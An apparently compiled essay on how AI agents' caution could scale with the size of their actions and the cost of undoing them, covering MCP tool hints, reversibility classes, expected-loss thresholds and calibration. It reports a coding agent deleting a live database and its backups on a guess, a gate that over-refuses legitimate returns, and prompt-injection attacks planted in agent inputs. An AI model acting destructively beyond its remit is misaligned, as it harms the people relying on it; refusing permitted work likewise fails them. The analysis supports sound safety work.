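# Scaling an AI agent's caution to the size of its actions and the cost of undoing them

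## Why the size of an action matters as well as its type

An AI agent is a large language model that uses software tools to act on outside systems, such as by editing files, sending email, running programs or paying invoices. Most of these actions would do little harm if mistaken, but a few could ruin the person who relied on the agent. Whoever builds or uses an agent therefore has to decide how careful it should be before each step, knowing that an agent that stops to ask about everything saves little work. People disagree about what an agent's caution should depend on, and in particular how it should increase with the amount at stake and with how hard a mistake is to undo.

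### Agents, tool calls and the people behind them

Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also requires a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. The loop matters for caution because an early mistake affects every later step, and the steps can run without anyone watching.

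A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside system. Many public tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Under MCP, each tool has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. A call consists of the tool's name and a value, called an argument, for each input. A refund tool, for example, might take a payment reference and an amount, so its name determines the type of action and the arguments determine its size.

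An engineer can place a gate between the model and the outside system. A gate is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates a call before it runs. Escalation usually means a confirmation request, where the agent pauses and asks a person to approve the action. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who bears the consequences of its mistakes. Its operator is the business or developer that deploys it and sets its permissions. If a bakery uses an invoicing agent that a software firm runs, the bakery is the principal and the firm is the operator. A company that runs an agent for its own accounts department is both.

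Caution can also come from training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good behaviour and adjust the model's parameters until it tends to reproduce them. A model trained on transcripts in which an assistant checks the recipient before paying will tend to check too. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reid and colleagues credit this method with much of today's agents' skill at planning and using tools.

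### What a rule by action type misses

The simplest policy goes by the type of tool, so an agent can read without approval but needs approval to delete. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports this by letting a tool carry four yes-or-no hints about whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside parties. According to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), these hints are most often used for confirmation prompts. A client program may run a read-only tool without asking but have the user confirm a destructive one. By default, the protocol treats a tool with no hints as destructive.

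The hints are part of the tool's definition, so they are the same for every call. The payments company Stripe, for example, offers agents a single tool for issuing refunds, "refunds.create", so a $5 refund and a $500,000 refund would carry the same hints. If an operator requires approval for every refund, someone will be interrupted all day to approve small ones, but waiving approval would let the $500,000 refund through unreviewed. No yes-or-no setting suits both calls, because they differ only in the amount given in the arguments. The tool's type is still informative, since a tool that only reads a balance cannot overpay anyone, but it doesn't show how expensive a mistaken refund could be. The maintainers' working group has on its agenda whether client programs should evaluate some hints at the time of the call.

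Deletion has the same problem, even though it moves no money. A delete call that removes a scratch file can be identical, except for the file's name, to one that removes something irreplaceable. In the case covered in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent also erased a year of lecture notes.

A more damaging example happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, describes a coding agent working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that engineers keep for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live customer database and its backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied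 that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, though this one fits the circumstances.

The command that did the damage was later published by the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Abdelwahab. It consists of the instruction "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume. With a different identifier, the same command would have deleted an unused test disk. Only someone who knew what the identifier referred to could have told the two commands apart. Abdelwahab writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius".

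### What a mistake costs

The argument needs four terms. Blast radius is how many people, records or systems an action affects, directly or through what depends on them. A reply meant for one colleague has a large blast radius if it goes to the whole company. Transaction magnitude is the quantity an action moves, usually money, such as the amount on a cheque. Recovery cost is the time, money and effort needed to restore what an action changed, plus whatever nobody can restore. Someone who loses a phone pays for a new one, spends an evening resetting passwords, and loses any photographs that weren't backed up. The recovery window is the period during which someone can still undo an action, or undo it at a low recovery cost. Some email programs create a recovery window of a few seconds by holding each message after the user presses "send".

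The stakes of an action are the loss if it turns out to be wrong, and a short formula puts the pieces together:

loss if wrong = (share not recovered × amount) + recovery effort + harm done before recovery

The first two terms make up the recovery cost. If an action moves no money, the "amount" is the value of whatever it changed. Blast radius mostly affects the other terms, since more records take longer to rebuild and more people suffer in the meantime. The share not recovered depends on the recovery window, and may be close to 0 while the window is open and close to 1 after it closes.

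*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that calculates something similar to that share. It searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse a proposed one and scores what it finds between 0 and 1. A step with a true inverse keeps its full weight. If the agent could only compensate for the step, the system reduces the score by a loss factor, and a step with an outside side effect scores zero. Because the score is a fraction, it must be combined with an amount to give a loss. The last two terms of the formula reflect a warning in Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) that even when compensation is possible, an action can use up time and hurt people before the compensation happens.

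Here is an example of the formula with invented figures. Suppose an agent orders a $500 desk that nobody wanted, and the shop refunds the full price. Someone spends an hour, worth $30, arranging the return, and the bank charges $10 because the account runs short before the refund arrives. Now suppose the agent instead sends $500 to the wrong account by a method that doesn't allow the payment to be recalled. Someone again spends an hour trying to recover the money, and the bank again charges $10.

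| | Share not recovered × amount | Recovery effort | Harm before recovery | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable purchase | 0 × $500 = $0 | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Final transfer | 1 × $500 = $500 | $30 | $10 | $540 |

At equal amounts, the final transfer loses more than thirteen times as much as the refundable order. But if the refundable order is a hundred times larger, the bank's charge grows in proportion to $1,000 and the cost of the hour's work stays the same. The loss is then $1,030, nearly twice that of the small final transfer. The likely loss therefore depends on both the amount and the chance of a refund.

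The share of 1 in the second row assumes that the recipient keeps the money. Reid and colleagues explain why a sender should plan on a share close to 1. Once an action reaches another organisation, the sender cannot reverse it alone, and any remedy takes as long as the people or legal processes involved.

The PocketOS deletion shows how large the last two terms can be. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, then spent a day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars at rental desks that had no record of them. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab's account, however, reports that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data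 back. If so, the first term fell to roughly zero, but the deletion still led to a day of rebuilding and left customers stranded. A record of only whether the deletion proved reversible would omit both.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane writes, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. An agent deciding whether to delete something may have no better estimate of whether the deletion can be undone. Railway has since made this easier to estimate. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), deletions of this kind can now be undone for 48 hours.

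### How many tools change things, and how many move money

All this would matter little if agents mostly read and summarised. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the best count of what they can do. It covers 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 on 19,388 public MCP servers, which are small programs that each package one or more tools. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. People who independently labelled samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time.

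Action tools made up 36% of the tools on offer, but their share of downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end. Download figures exist for only 3,854 of the servers. They count installations, and Stein credits each installation to every tool on the server, so they are a better guide to what developers set up than to what agents then do.

The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of the servers in the study. This counts servers with at least one payment tool, not the tools themselves. Payment tools typically take an amount and a recipient as inputs, so a gate that scales caution to size can read the amount from the call.

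A call to a general-purpose tool, such as one that controls a web browser or a mouse, may not include the amount. A click on a "buy" button can spend as much as a payment call, but the click's arguments need not contain a price. General-purpose tools' share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%. Stein regards narrow tools as easier to govern, and this holds for a gate that reads amounts.

The study also rates each tool's stakes by matching it to an occupation and using a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, though finance has more high-stakes tools than the general pattern would predict. These ratings are still by type, so a trading tool gets the same score whether it buys a single share or empties the account. Stein suggests that future classifications might separate actions by reversibility and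 consequence. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible also gives every call equal weight.

### Four views, and what divides them

People who accept that size and recovery both matter still disagree about what should govern an agent's caution. There are four main answers:

- Undoing first: before anything else, find out whether anyone can reverse the action, and slow down where nobody can.
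- Expected loss: multiply the probability that the action is wrong by the loss if it is, and let caution follow the product.
- Operator limits: have the operator fix caps and approval rules in gates that the model cannot talk its way past.
- Trained judgement: train the model to recognise high stakes and its own uncertainty, and to stop or ask accordingly.

The views overlap in practice. Waghmare and Sufi, whose classes of reversibility are the most developed version of the first, do not offer them as a replacement for measures of severity. The MCP maintainers want safety guarantees to rest on deterministic controls, yet they see a use for hints. Anthropic presents a model's readiness to act on its own uncertainty as a complement to outside safeguards. The disagreements come out over narrower questions:

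- How long does an action stay undoable, and does the agent know when the window shuts?
- Does a small permanent action call for more caution than a large reversible one?
- Do agents show monotone caution, meaning caution that never falls as the stakes rise, other things being equal?
- Do agents read the amounts correctly, which a mistaken transfer of crypto tokens in February 2026 put in doubt?
- Is a sum large in itself, or only as a share of what the principal has?
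- When should an agent look at cumulative exposure, the total stakes of a series of actions that may each be small?
- How many confirmation requests can a person answer before approval becomes a habit?
- Can the rewards used in training make caution grow with the stakes without making the agent useless?

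## The view that whether an action can be undone comes first

On this view, an agent should first establish whether anyone could undo an action if it turned out to be wrong. If so, the agent may go ahead, since people can correct its mistakes as they find them; otherwise, it should stop and ask. The strict definition of reversibility comes from classical planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. As *POLAR* recounts, an action is reversible in this sense if some sequence of later actions restores the state that existed before it. Researchers in reinforcement learning have pursued a similar aim by penalising agents for changes that cut off states they could otherwise have reached.

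### The case for asking about recovery first

When an action can be undone, restoring the old state repairs a mistake whatever its cause, even one that nobody foresaw. The agent may have misread the request, obeyed an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page, or guessed wrongly what a file contained. If the action is permanent, the agent can't repair the mistake even if it reasons better afterward.

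Judging whether an action can be undone also takes less information than estimating its expected loss, which requires the probability that the action is wrong. That probability is hard to know for a task the agent has not done before. Whether a payment system allows recalls does not depend on how often the agent errs, so someone can record it before the agent starts. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which sorts agent actions in a similar way, defines a "reversibility ratio" for a whole task and argues that the task's tools determine this ratio before execution begins.

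Operators can also change whether an action can be undone. Making a model err less often is difficult, but an operator can have a tool save a copy of a file before overwriting it, or hold a hotel room before paying for it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe such a hold as a provisional effect that replaces a final one and expires by itself. After the PocketOS incident, Railway similarly gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion.

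### The five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi offer the most developed scheme of this kind. They sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a policy for each. Several examples below involve Git, a program that records successive versions of code.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Listing the code changes that are ready to save in Git | Act without asking |
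| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the earlier state exactly | Saving those changes as a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Creating a database table, which someone can delete again, though a trace may remain | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab, which can lose an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
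| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it | Running a database command that overwrites records and saves the result at once | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Exact restoration, as promised in R1, has three requirements. Suppose an agent changes the prices on a bakery's order form. There must be a complete record of the old prices, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. The bakery must already be able to restore the old prices without outside help. And nobody outside the bakery can have seen or acted on the new prices. A log of changes might meet only the first requirement.

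Crane had to wait for Railway's help to undo the PocketOS deletion, so the deletion was R3 at best. The agent could have classified it that way before acting and should have asked first, whether or not the data later came back.

Because an action counts as reversible only if nobody outside has seen the change, disclosure counts as permanent. Trofimov and Novikov call the underlying problem "phantom compensation". For example, an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier starts work on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal cancels the offer but not the work, which the agent's software cannot control or reverse. The only protection is to control who sees the offer, and when. Waghmare and Sufi therefore place any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, and an operator cannot lower that class by keeping a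 backup.

They are less strict about side effects. If moving a meeting automatically notifies the guests, the class depends on whether someone can restore the old time. The authors concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance, since a reviewer who counts every notice as disclosure will assign higher classes.

A call's arguments can change its class. Each tool starts with a class for the broadest effect it could have, and an ordered list of rules then identifies narrower uses. A file-editing tool may have a preview setting that shows the proposed edit without changing the file, and a rule can lower the class of calls that use it. Such a rule should recognise a specific safe form rather than just check that dangerous words are absent, because a database command beginning with "SELECT" normally only reads but can call a function that does more than read. If no rule matches, the call keeps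 the tool's starting class. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

Operators can add their own exceptions if they record a reason. For example, an operator could keep "volumeDelete" in a high class and lower it only for the identifiers of known test disks, which would separate the two otherwise identical commands in the PocketOS case. An operator can also lower a file edit to R1 by saving the old version first, but the higher class applies unless the software confirms that the copy exists before the edit runs.

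### What the protocol's own hints convey

The Model Context Protocol already lets tools carry read-only and destructive hints, so a separate scheme needs some justification. One reason for it is that the protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, rather than permanent changes with reversible ones. Sending an email only adds a message, yet the sender cannot make the recipient forget it. Deleting a file is destructive, but a backup may restore it. The hints also don't state how to reverse an action, who has the authority to do so, what it would cost or how long the option lasts.

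To measure the difference, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches outside parties became R4. Among the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. No combination of hints produces R2. They then compared the results with their registry, a list of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers that they had classified with AI assistance. The classes differed for 118 of the 481 tools with usable hints. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of them and a lower one for 33. For 61 tools, whether the agent asks for approval would depend on which classification it used. Ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry carried a read-only hint. The registry's labels are drafts, so a mismatch does not show which classification is wrong.

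A tool's hints also stay the same however the agent uses it. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to amend the protocol, gives the example of a single "manage_files" tool that can both read and delete. The tool's author must mark it destructive, so client programs that follow the hint ask for confirmation even when the agent is only reading. The proposal would let a client send the intended arguments before the call and receive hints that fit them. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed the proposal as a draft in April 2026.

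*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, and each server in the sample had annotated either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9% of 98,291 tools carried a meaningful destructive hint, since the hint has no meaning on a tool that is also marked read-only.

Even a correct hint may have no effect. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source client programs and developer kits and found that a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of them. Of those, 32 had no approval step, and the other seven asked for approval with or without the hint.

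Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every client asked for approval unless a tool carried a hint marking it as safe. They paired each client with each destructive tool in their sample. The share of pairs in which the tool could run without approval would fall from 74.9% to 5.4%. But for tools that their detection software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%. So it is possible to declare in advance whether an action can be undone, but existing declarations are too sparse and too coarse for an agent to rely on.

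### How well the classes hold up

In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 333 of the 536 tools (62.1%) are R0, 31 (5.8%) are R1, 18 (3.4%) are R2, 39 (7.3%) are R3 and 115 (21.5%) are R4. Most are therefore at one end of the scale or the other. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are irreversible and only 31 are fully restorable. Before any argument rules apply, Waghmare and Sufi's gate would require approval for the 172 tools rated R2 or higher, compared with all 203 under a much simpler rule that requires approval for every change.

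Sufi, a co-author, did the only review of the labels. He reviewed 150 tools, including every one in R1 and R2, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. He left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, 75 matched the registry, 67 received a higher class and six a lower one. This was not an independent check, and the match rate does not measure accuracy, but the pattern of disagreement is still informative. Sufi confirmed 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. The sample contained so many tools from the middle classes that it makes the registry look less consistent than it is. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%.

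The problem with R1 matters more than the overall rate because R1 is the only class in which the scheme lets an agent change something without prior approval or a budget. Sufi moved 15 tools from R1 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4, often because the two ratings were based on different assumptions about who might see the change or who could reverse it. In the paper's experiments with files, Git, databases and browsers, documented undo steps also failed under some conditions.

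Waghmare and Sufi then applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the pauses each would have caused. The runs came from two benchmarks: AgentDojo, which plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. They compared their classes with a rule that requires approval before every change and one that requires it only for high-severity actions.

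Their version of the classes includes a "session guard", which takes into account the agent's earlier actions. Once the agent has read any data, the guard reclassifies as R4 every call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination.

| Approval rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
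| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Classes, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard paused all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the rule that asks before every change. All 11 came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, and the guard paused them only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. That is a reasonable precaution, since the address an agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Without it, the guard paused the same number of attack actions as the simpler rule and made only four fewer approval requests out of nearly 1,900. So the improvement came from a broader definition of disclosure, and the finer grades of recoverability added almost nothing.

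Sorting by recoverability also did not reduce interruptions as hoped. Saving copies of files first removed only one request from the harmless runs. All the recordings came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. Because nobody reran the agents, the replay does not show how they would have behaved after a refusal.

### Searching for a way back

Waghmare and Sufi look up a class that someone has declared, while POLAR works out whether each call can be undone. A person first records how the effects of every tool that changes something relate to those of other tools, and gives each entry a weight of up to 1 to express confidence in it. An exact reversal keeps that weight, a compensation scores weight × (1 − loss), and an effect outside the system, such as an email, scores 0. A step that is reversible only while some condition holds, such as a booking still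 being open, scores its full weight if the condition holds now and 0 otherwise. A step that uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate, scores 0.

When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR goes through them from last to first, looks for a step that would reverse each one, and checks the conditions against the current records. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

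score = min(score of step 1, …, score of step n)

The tested version of POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80. With a hypothetical weight of 0.95, a compensation that loses 10% scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and is blocked. A plan that contains even one email scores 0, however easy the rest is to reverse. The search shows that an undo route exists in theory, but POLAR does not carry it out to check that it works.

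The paper tests this on τ²-bench with six small and mid-sized models in three settings (an airline, a shop and a telecoms company), making 150 attempts for each combination of model and setting. Task reward measures how well the agent handled the customer's request, from 0 to 1. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models and fell for the two strongest. On the shop tasks, it fell for five of the six, including GPT-OSS-120B, which dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. Scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations.

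A plausible explanation for the shop results is that POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse, but how hard an action is to reverse doesn't indicate whether it is a mistake. The calls it blocked most often there were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers often want. POLAR scores these calls 0 because they have effects outside the system. The guide for writing POLAR's entries even puts handing a customer over to a human in the same category as sending an email, although a handover is usually the cautious choice.

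The airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate test with one model, the authors removed every relation except exact reversal. No airline tool has an exact reversal, so POLAR then refused almost every change. Task reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak agents make many wrong changes, and a gate that blocks nearly all changes will stop some of them. The authors acknowledge that the test does not separate their method from plain refusal, and that task reward does not measure harm prevented.

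### What a class leaves out

A class describes one call that succeeds as requested. Trofimov and Novikov give an example in which every call succeeds and the result is still wrong. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, finds that it has overspent, and cancels the hotel, but is left with a non-refundable flight. They also argue that a single scale from reversible to irreversible leaves out some of what an agent needs to know. If a payment call times out, for example, the agent has to know whether retrying would pay the bill twice, which is separate from whether it could get the money back.

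The main objection concerns size. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that changing a preference on one record and sending a notice to fifty thousand users may both be "technically reversible" but do not belong in the same approval tier. Waghmare and Sufi could answer that the notice is a disclosure and therefore R4. But the objection still applies to private edits. If an agent makes the same private edit to one customer record or to fifty thousand, with saved copies of them all, both edits are R1, even though the larger one could misdirect thousands of orders before anyone restores the records. Similarly, an email that proposes lunch and an email that leaks a customer database are both R4.

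Waghmare and Sufi accept the point, and intend their classes to supplement severity judgements, permissions and field-specific limits. Their own policy accounts for size only through the pre-approved budget for R2 actions, which they left out of their replay.

This reply narrows the view considerably. If a call changes nothing, or if the principal can restore the old state quickly and exactly, its class may be enough to let the agent proceed. But more than half of the tools that change anything are in R4, where the class doesn't distinguish one call from another. An operator who follows the suggested policy strictly must authorise every lunch invitation. To avoid this, the operator needs another way to rank permanent actions, and the obvious candidates are how likely each is to be wrong and how much would be lost.

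## The view that expected loss should decide

On this view, an agent should scale its caution to each action's expected loss (probability of error × loss if wrong), whatever the type of action. Each confirmation request takes up someone's time and attention, which should go where they prevent the most loss. An agent can't unsend a mistaken lunch invitation, but the mistake does almost no harm, so the agent can send lunch invitations without asking.

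Suppose a bookkeeper has time to check twenty of an agent's calls a day, each check takes equally long, and she catches every error. She prevents the most loss by checking the twenty calls with the highest expected loss. If she checked a call with an expected loss of $2 and let through one with an expected loss of $30, swapping the two would save $28 on average and take no more of her time. If she always checked deletions, or never checked emails, she would sometimes check a call with a lower expected loss than one she let through, so she should not have a fixed rule for any type of action.

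### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, it causes a loss of L with probability p and no loss otherwise, so the expected cost is p × L. If it asks, and the person always catches an error, the cost is c whether or not the action was wrong. Asking is therefore cheaper when

p × L > c

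Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest loss that justifies a question:

L > c / p

The same rule can be written as a confidence threshold, under which the agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c/L. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold minimises the expected loss, provided the probabilities are accurate. The agent should be at least 75% sure before it acts if an error is four times as bad as asking a question, and at least 99% sure if an error is a hundred times as bad.

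The idea goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern recognition systems, such as programs that read handwritten digits. Such a program can reject an input instead of guessing. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow set one cost for misclassifying and another for rejecting, and that the best strategy is to reject whenever the expected cost of classifying exceeds the cost of rejecting. By the same rule, an agent should ask for confirmation before a tool call when p × L > c, where p is the probability of error, L is the resulting loss, and c is the cost of asking. A digit reader can keep one confidence threshold if all its misreadings cost the same, but an agent that makes payments needs a higher threshold for larger amounts. *CASEL* (2026) simulates a controller that estimates the product of failure probability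 and consequence before each tool call.

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its payments wrong, and each question it asks takes $1 worth of attention. Asking is worthwhile when a mistake would lose more than $1 / 0.02 = $50. If a transfer is final and a mistake has no other costs, the loss is the whole amount, so the agent should ask about transfers above $50. With another payment method, the payer can recover 90% of the money after $5 of effort. The loss on an amount A is then 0.10 × A + $5, so the agent should ask only when A is above $450.

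| | Ask about final transfers above | Ask about 90% recoverable payments above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% error rate, reviewer catches every error | $50 | $450 |
| 4% error rate, reviewer catches every error | $25 | $200 |
| 2% error rate, reviewer misses a third | $75 | $700 |
| 4% error rate, reviewer misses a third | $37.50 | $325 |

Doubling the error rate halves the loss needed to justify a question, from $50 to $25. The threshold for recoverable payments falls by more than half, because the fixed $5 of effort is a larger share of $25 than of $50.

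If the reviewer misses a third of errors, a question still costs $1 but removes only two-thirds of the expected loss. The condition for asking becomes ⅔ × p × L > c, which raises the threshold by half. An agent with a worse reviewer should ask less often because each question prevents less loss. Large payments also stay risky after review. A final transfer of $10,000 has an expected loss of $200 without review and about $67 with it, so the operator may want a further safeguard.

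This calculation assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct action, and the result changes if the agent hands over the whole task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent can pass its task to a senior one that succeeds with probability q. At the last step, the junior should do so if its own probability of success is below q − (cost of handing over / L). As the loss L grows, this threshold approaches q but never exceeds it. An agent that is right 98% of the time should therefore never hand over to someone who is right 95% of the time, however large the loss. It could still gain from a reviewer who only stops bad payments.

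### What someone has to estimate

Applying the rule requires a cost of asking, a loss and an error probability. The cost of asking includes any delay as well as the reviewer's time, and it can change whether the agent should ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask when its diagnosis is less than 82% likely to be right. The threshold is 59% at a cost of 3 units and 24% at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

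Losses are harder to estimate when they aren't financial. Someone has to decide how bad it is to leak a customer list compared with interrupting a colleague. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) puts numbers on such judgements for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It assigns a loss of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction and 2 to asking about one. For a clear and safe instruction, the loss is 4 for refusing and 1 for asking. If an instruction must be either clear and safe or unsafe, the robot minimises expected loss by executing it when the probability that it is safe is above 18/19 (about 95%), refusing when that probability is below 40%, and asking in between. Raising the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 would move the upper threshold to about 99%.

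Derner tested the gate on written instructions with three small language models. On household instructions, its average loss was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, including a model whose prompt listed the losses. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. When Derner applied it unchanged to two new kinds of robot work, its loss was significantly lower in only nine of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher. Derner scored every method with the same loss table that the gate uses to minimise expected loss, so the test shows that the thresholds work as intended but not that the losses in the table are right. Derner describes those losses as a preference rather than an estimate.

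The error probability has to be calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) call a confidence estimate calibrated if it matches the fraction of predictions made with that confidence that turn out correct. If an agent is 90% sure about each of 100 payments, about 90 should be right. In the example above, an agent that reports a 1% error rate when the true rate is 4% would ask only about final transfers above $100, when it should ask about those above $25. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a steady bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more.

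Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. As Lin and colleagues point out, a forecaster who always reports the average success rate is perfectly calibrated. If an agent attaches 98% confidence to every payment and gets 98% of them right, its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which payments to check. A measure called AUROC shows how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

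A rough estimate of the chance of error is often enough. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that an error in a probability estimate causes no loss unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. If asking a question costs $1, an agent should ask about an irreversible $5 transfer only if the chance of error exceeds 20%, and about a $5,000 transfer if it exceeds 0.02%. An agent that knows only that the error rate is between 1% and 10% can therefore make the $5 transfer without asking and ask about the $5,000 one. It needs a more precise estimate only for transfers between $10 and $100.

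### Rare losses that an average hides

Expected loss is an average, and two agents with the same average can pose different dangers. Suppose that in 10,000 payments, agent A makes 200 mistakes that lose $50 each, while agent B makes one mistake that loses $10,000. Both lose $1 per payment on average. A small firm could cover A's losses and would probably notice them in time to fix the cause, but B's mistake could put the firm out of business.

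Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, argue that controlling the average loss is not enough where one catastrophic error can outweigh everything else. They use conditional value at risk, which is the average loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 1% of 10,000 payments, it is the average of the 100 largest losses. A's 100 payments each lost $50, so the average is $50. One of B's lost $10,000 and the other 99 lost nothing, so the average is $100.

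| | Average loss per payment | Average over the worst 1% | Average over the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $1 | $50 | $50 |
| Agent B | $1 | $100 | $1,000 |

A simpler measure, value at risk, gives only the loss at the edge of the worst share. For agent B it is zero at the 1% level, because 99.99% of the payments lose nothing. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula for the conditional version that also works for such lumpy losses. If α is the chosen share, then

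conditional value at risk = the minimum, over all values of t, of t + (average amount by which losses exceed t) / α

For agent B and α = 1%, the minimum is at t = $0, which gives $1 / 0.01 = $100. For agent A, the minimum is at t = $50, which no loss exceeds, so the result is $50.

An operator could apply this measure alongside expected loss. With a cap of $200 on the average loss over the worst 0.1% of payments, agent A passes and agent B fails. B would then have to ask about its large payments even if its expected loss were below the cost of a question. If the reviewer missed a third of errors, B's figure would fall only to about $333, still above the cap, so the operator would have to find a better reviewer or limit the size of payments.

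The drawback is that the outcomes that matter most appear least often in the records. A log of 1,000 payments has about a 90% chance of containing no mistake of B's kind. Chen and colleagues find a similar problem with their method for keeping the measure near a target as decisions accumulate. It needs about 100 times as many decisions to guarantee a gap from the target one-tenth as large, while comparable methods for controlling an average need about ten times as many. They tested it on investment portfolios and toxic text, where data on losses is easier to collect than data on wrong tool calls.

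### Whether agents know how often they are wrong

Critics object that the error probability usually has to come from the agent, and agents estimate it badly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks, and every model was overconfident. In one experiment, a model could accept or decline each of a series of contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates, but they overestimated their chances of success. In longer programming tasks, every Claude Sonnet model in the study became more overconfident as it worked.

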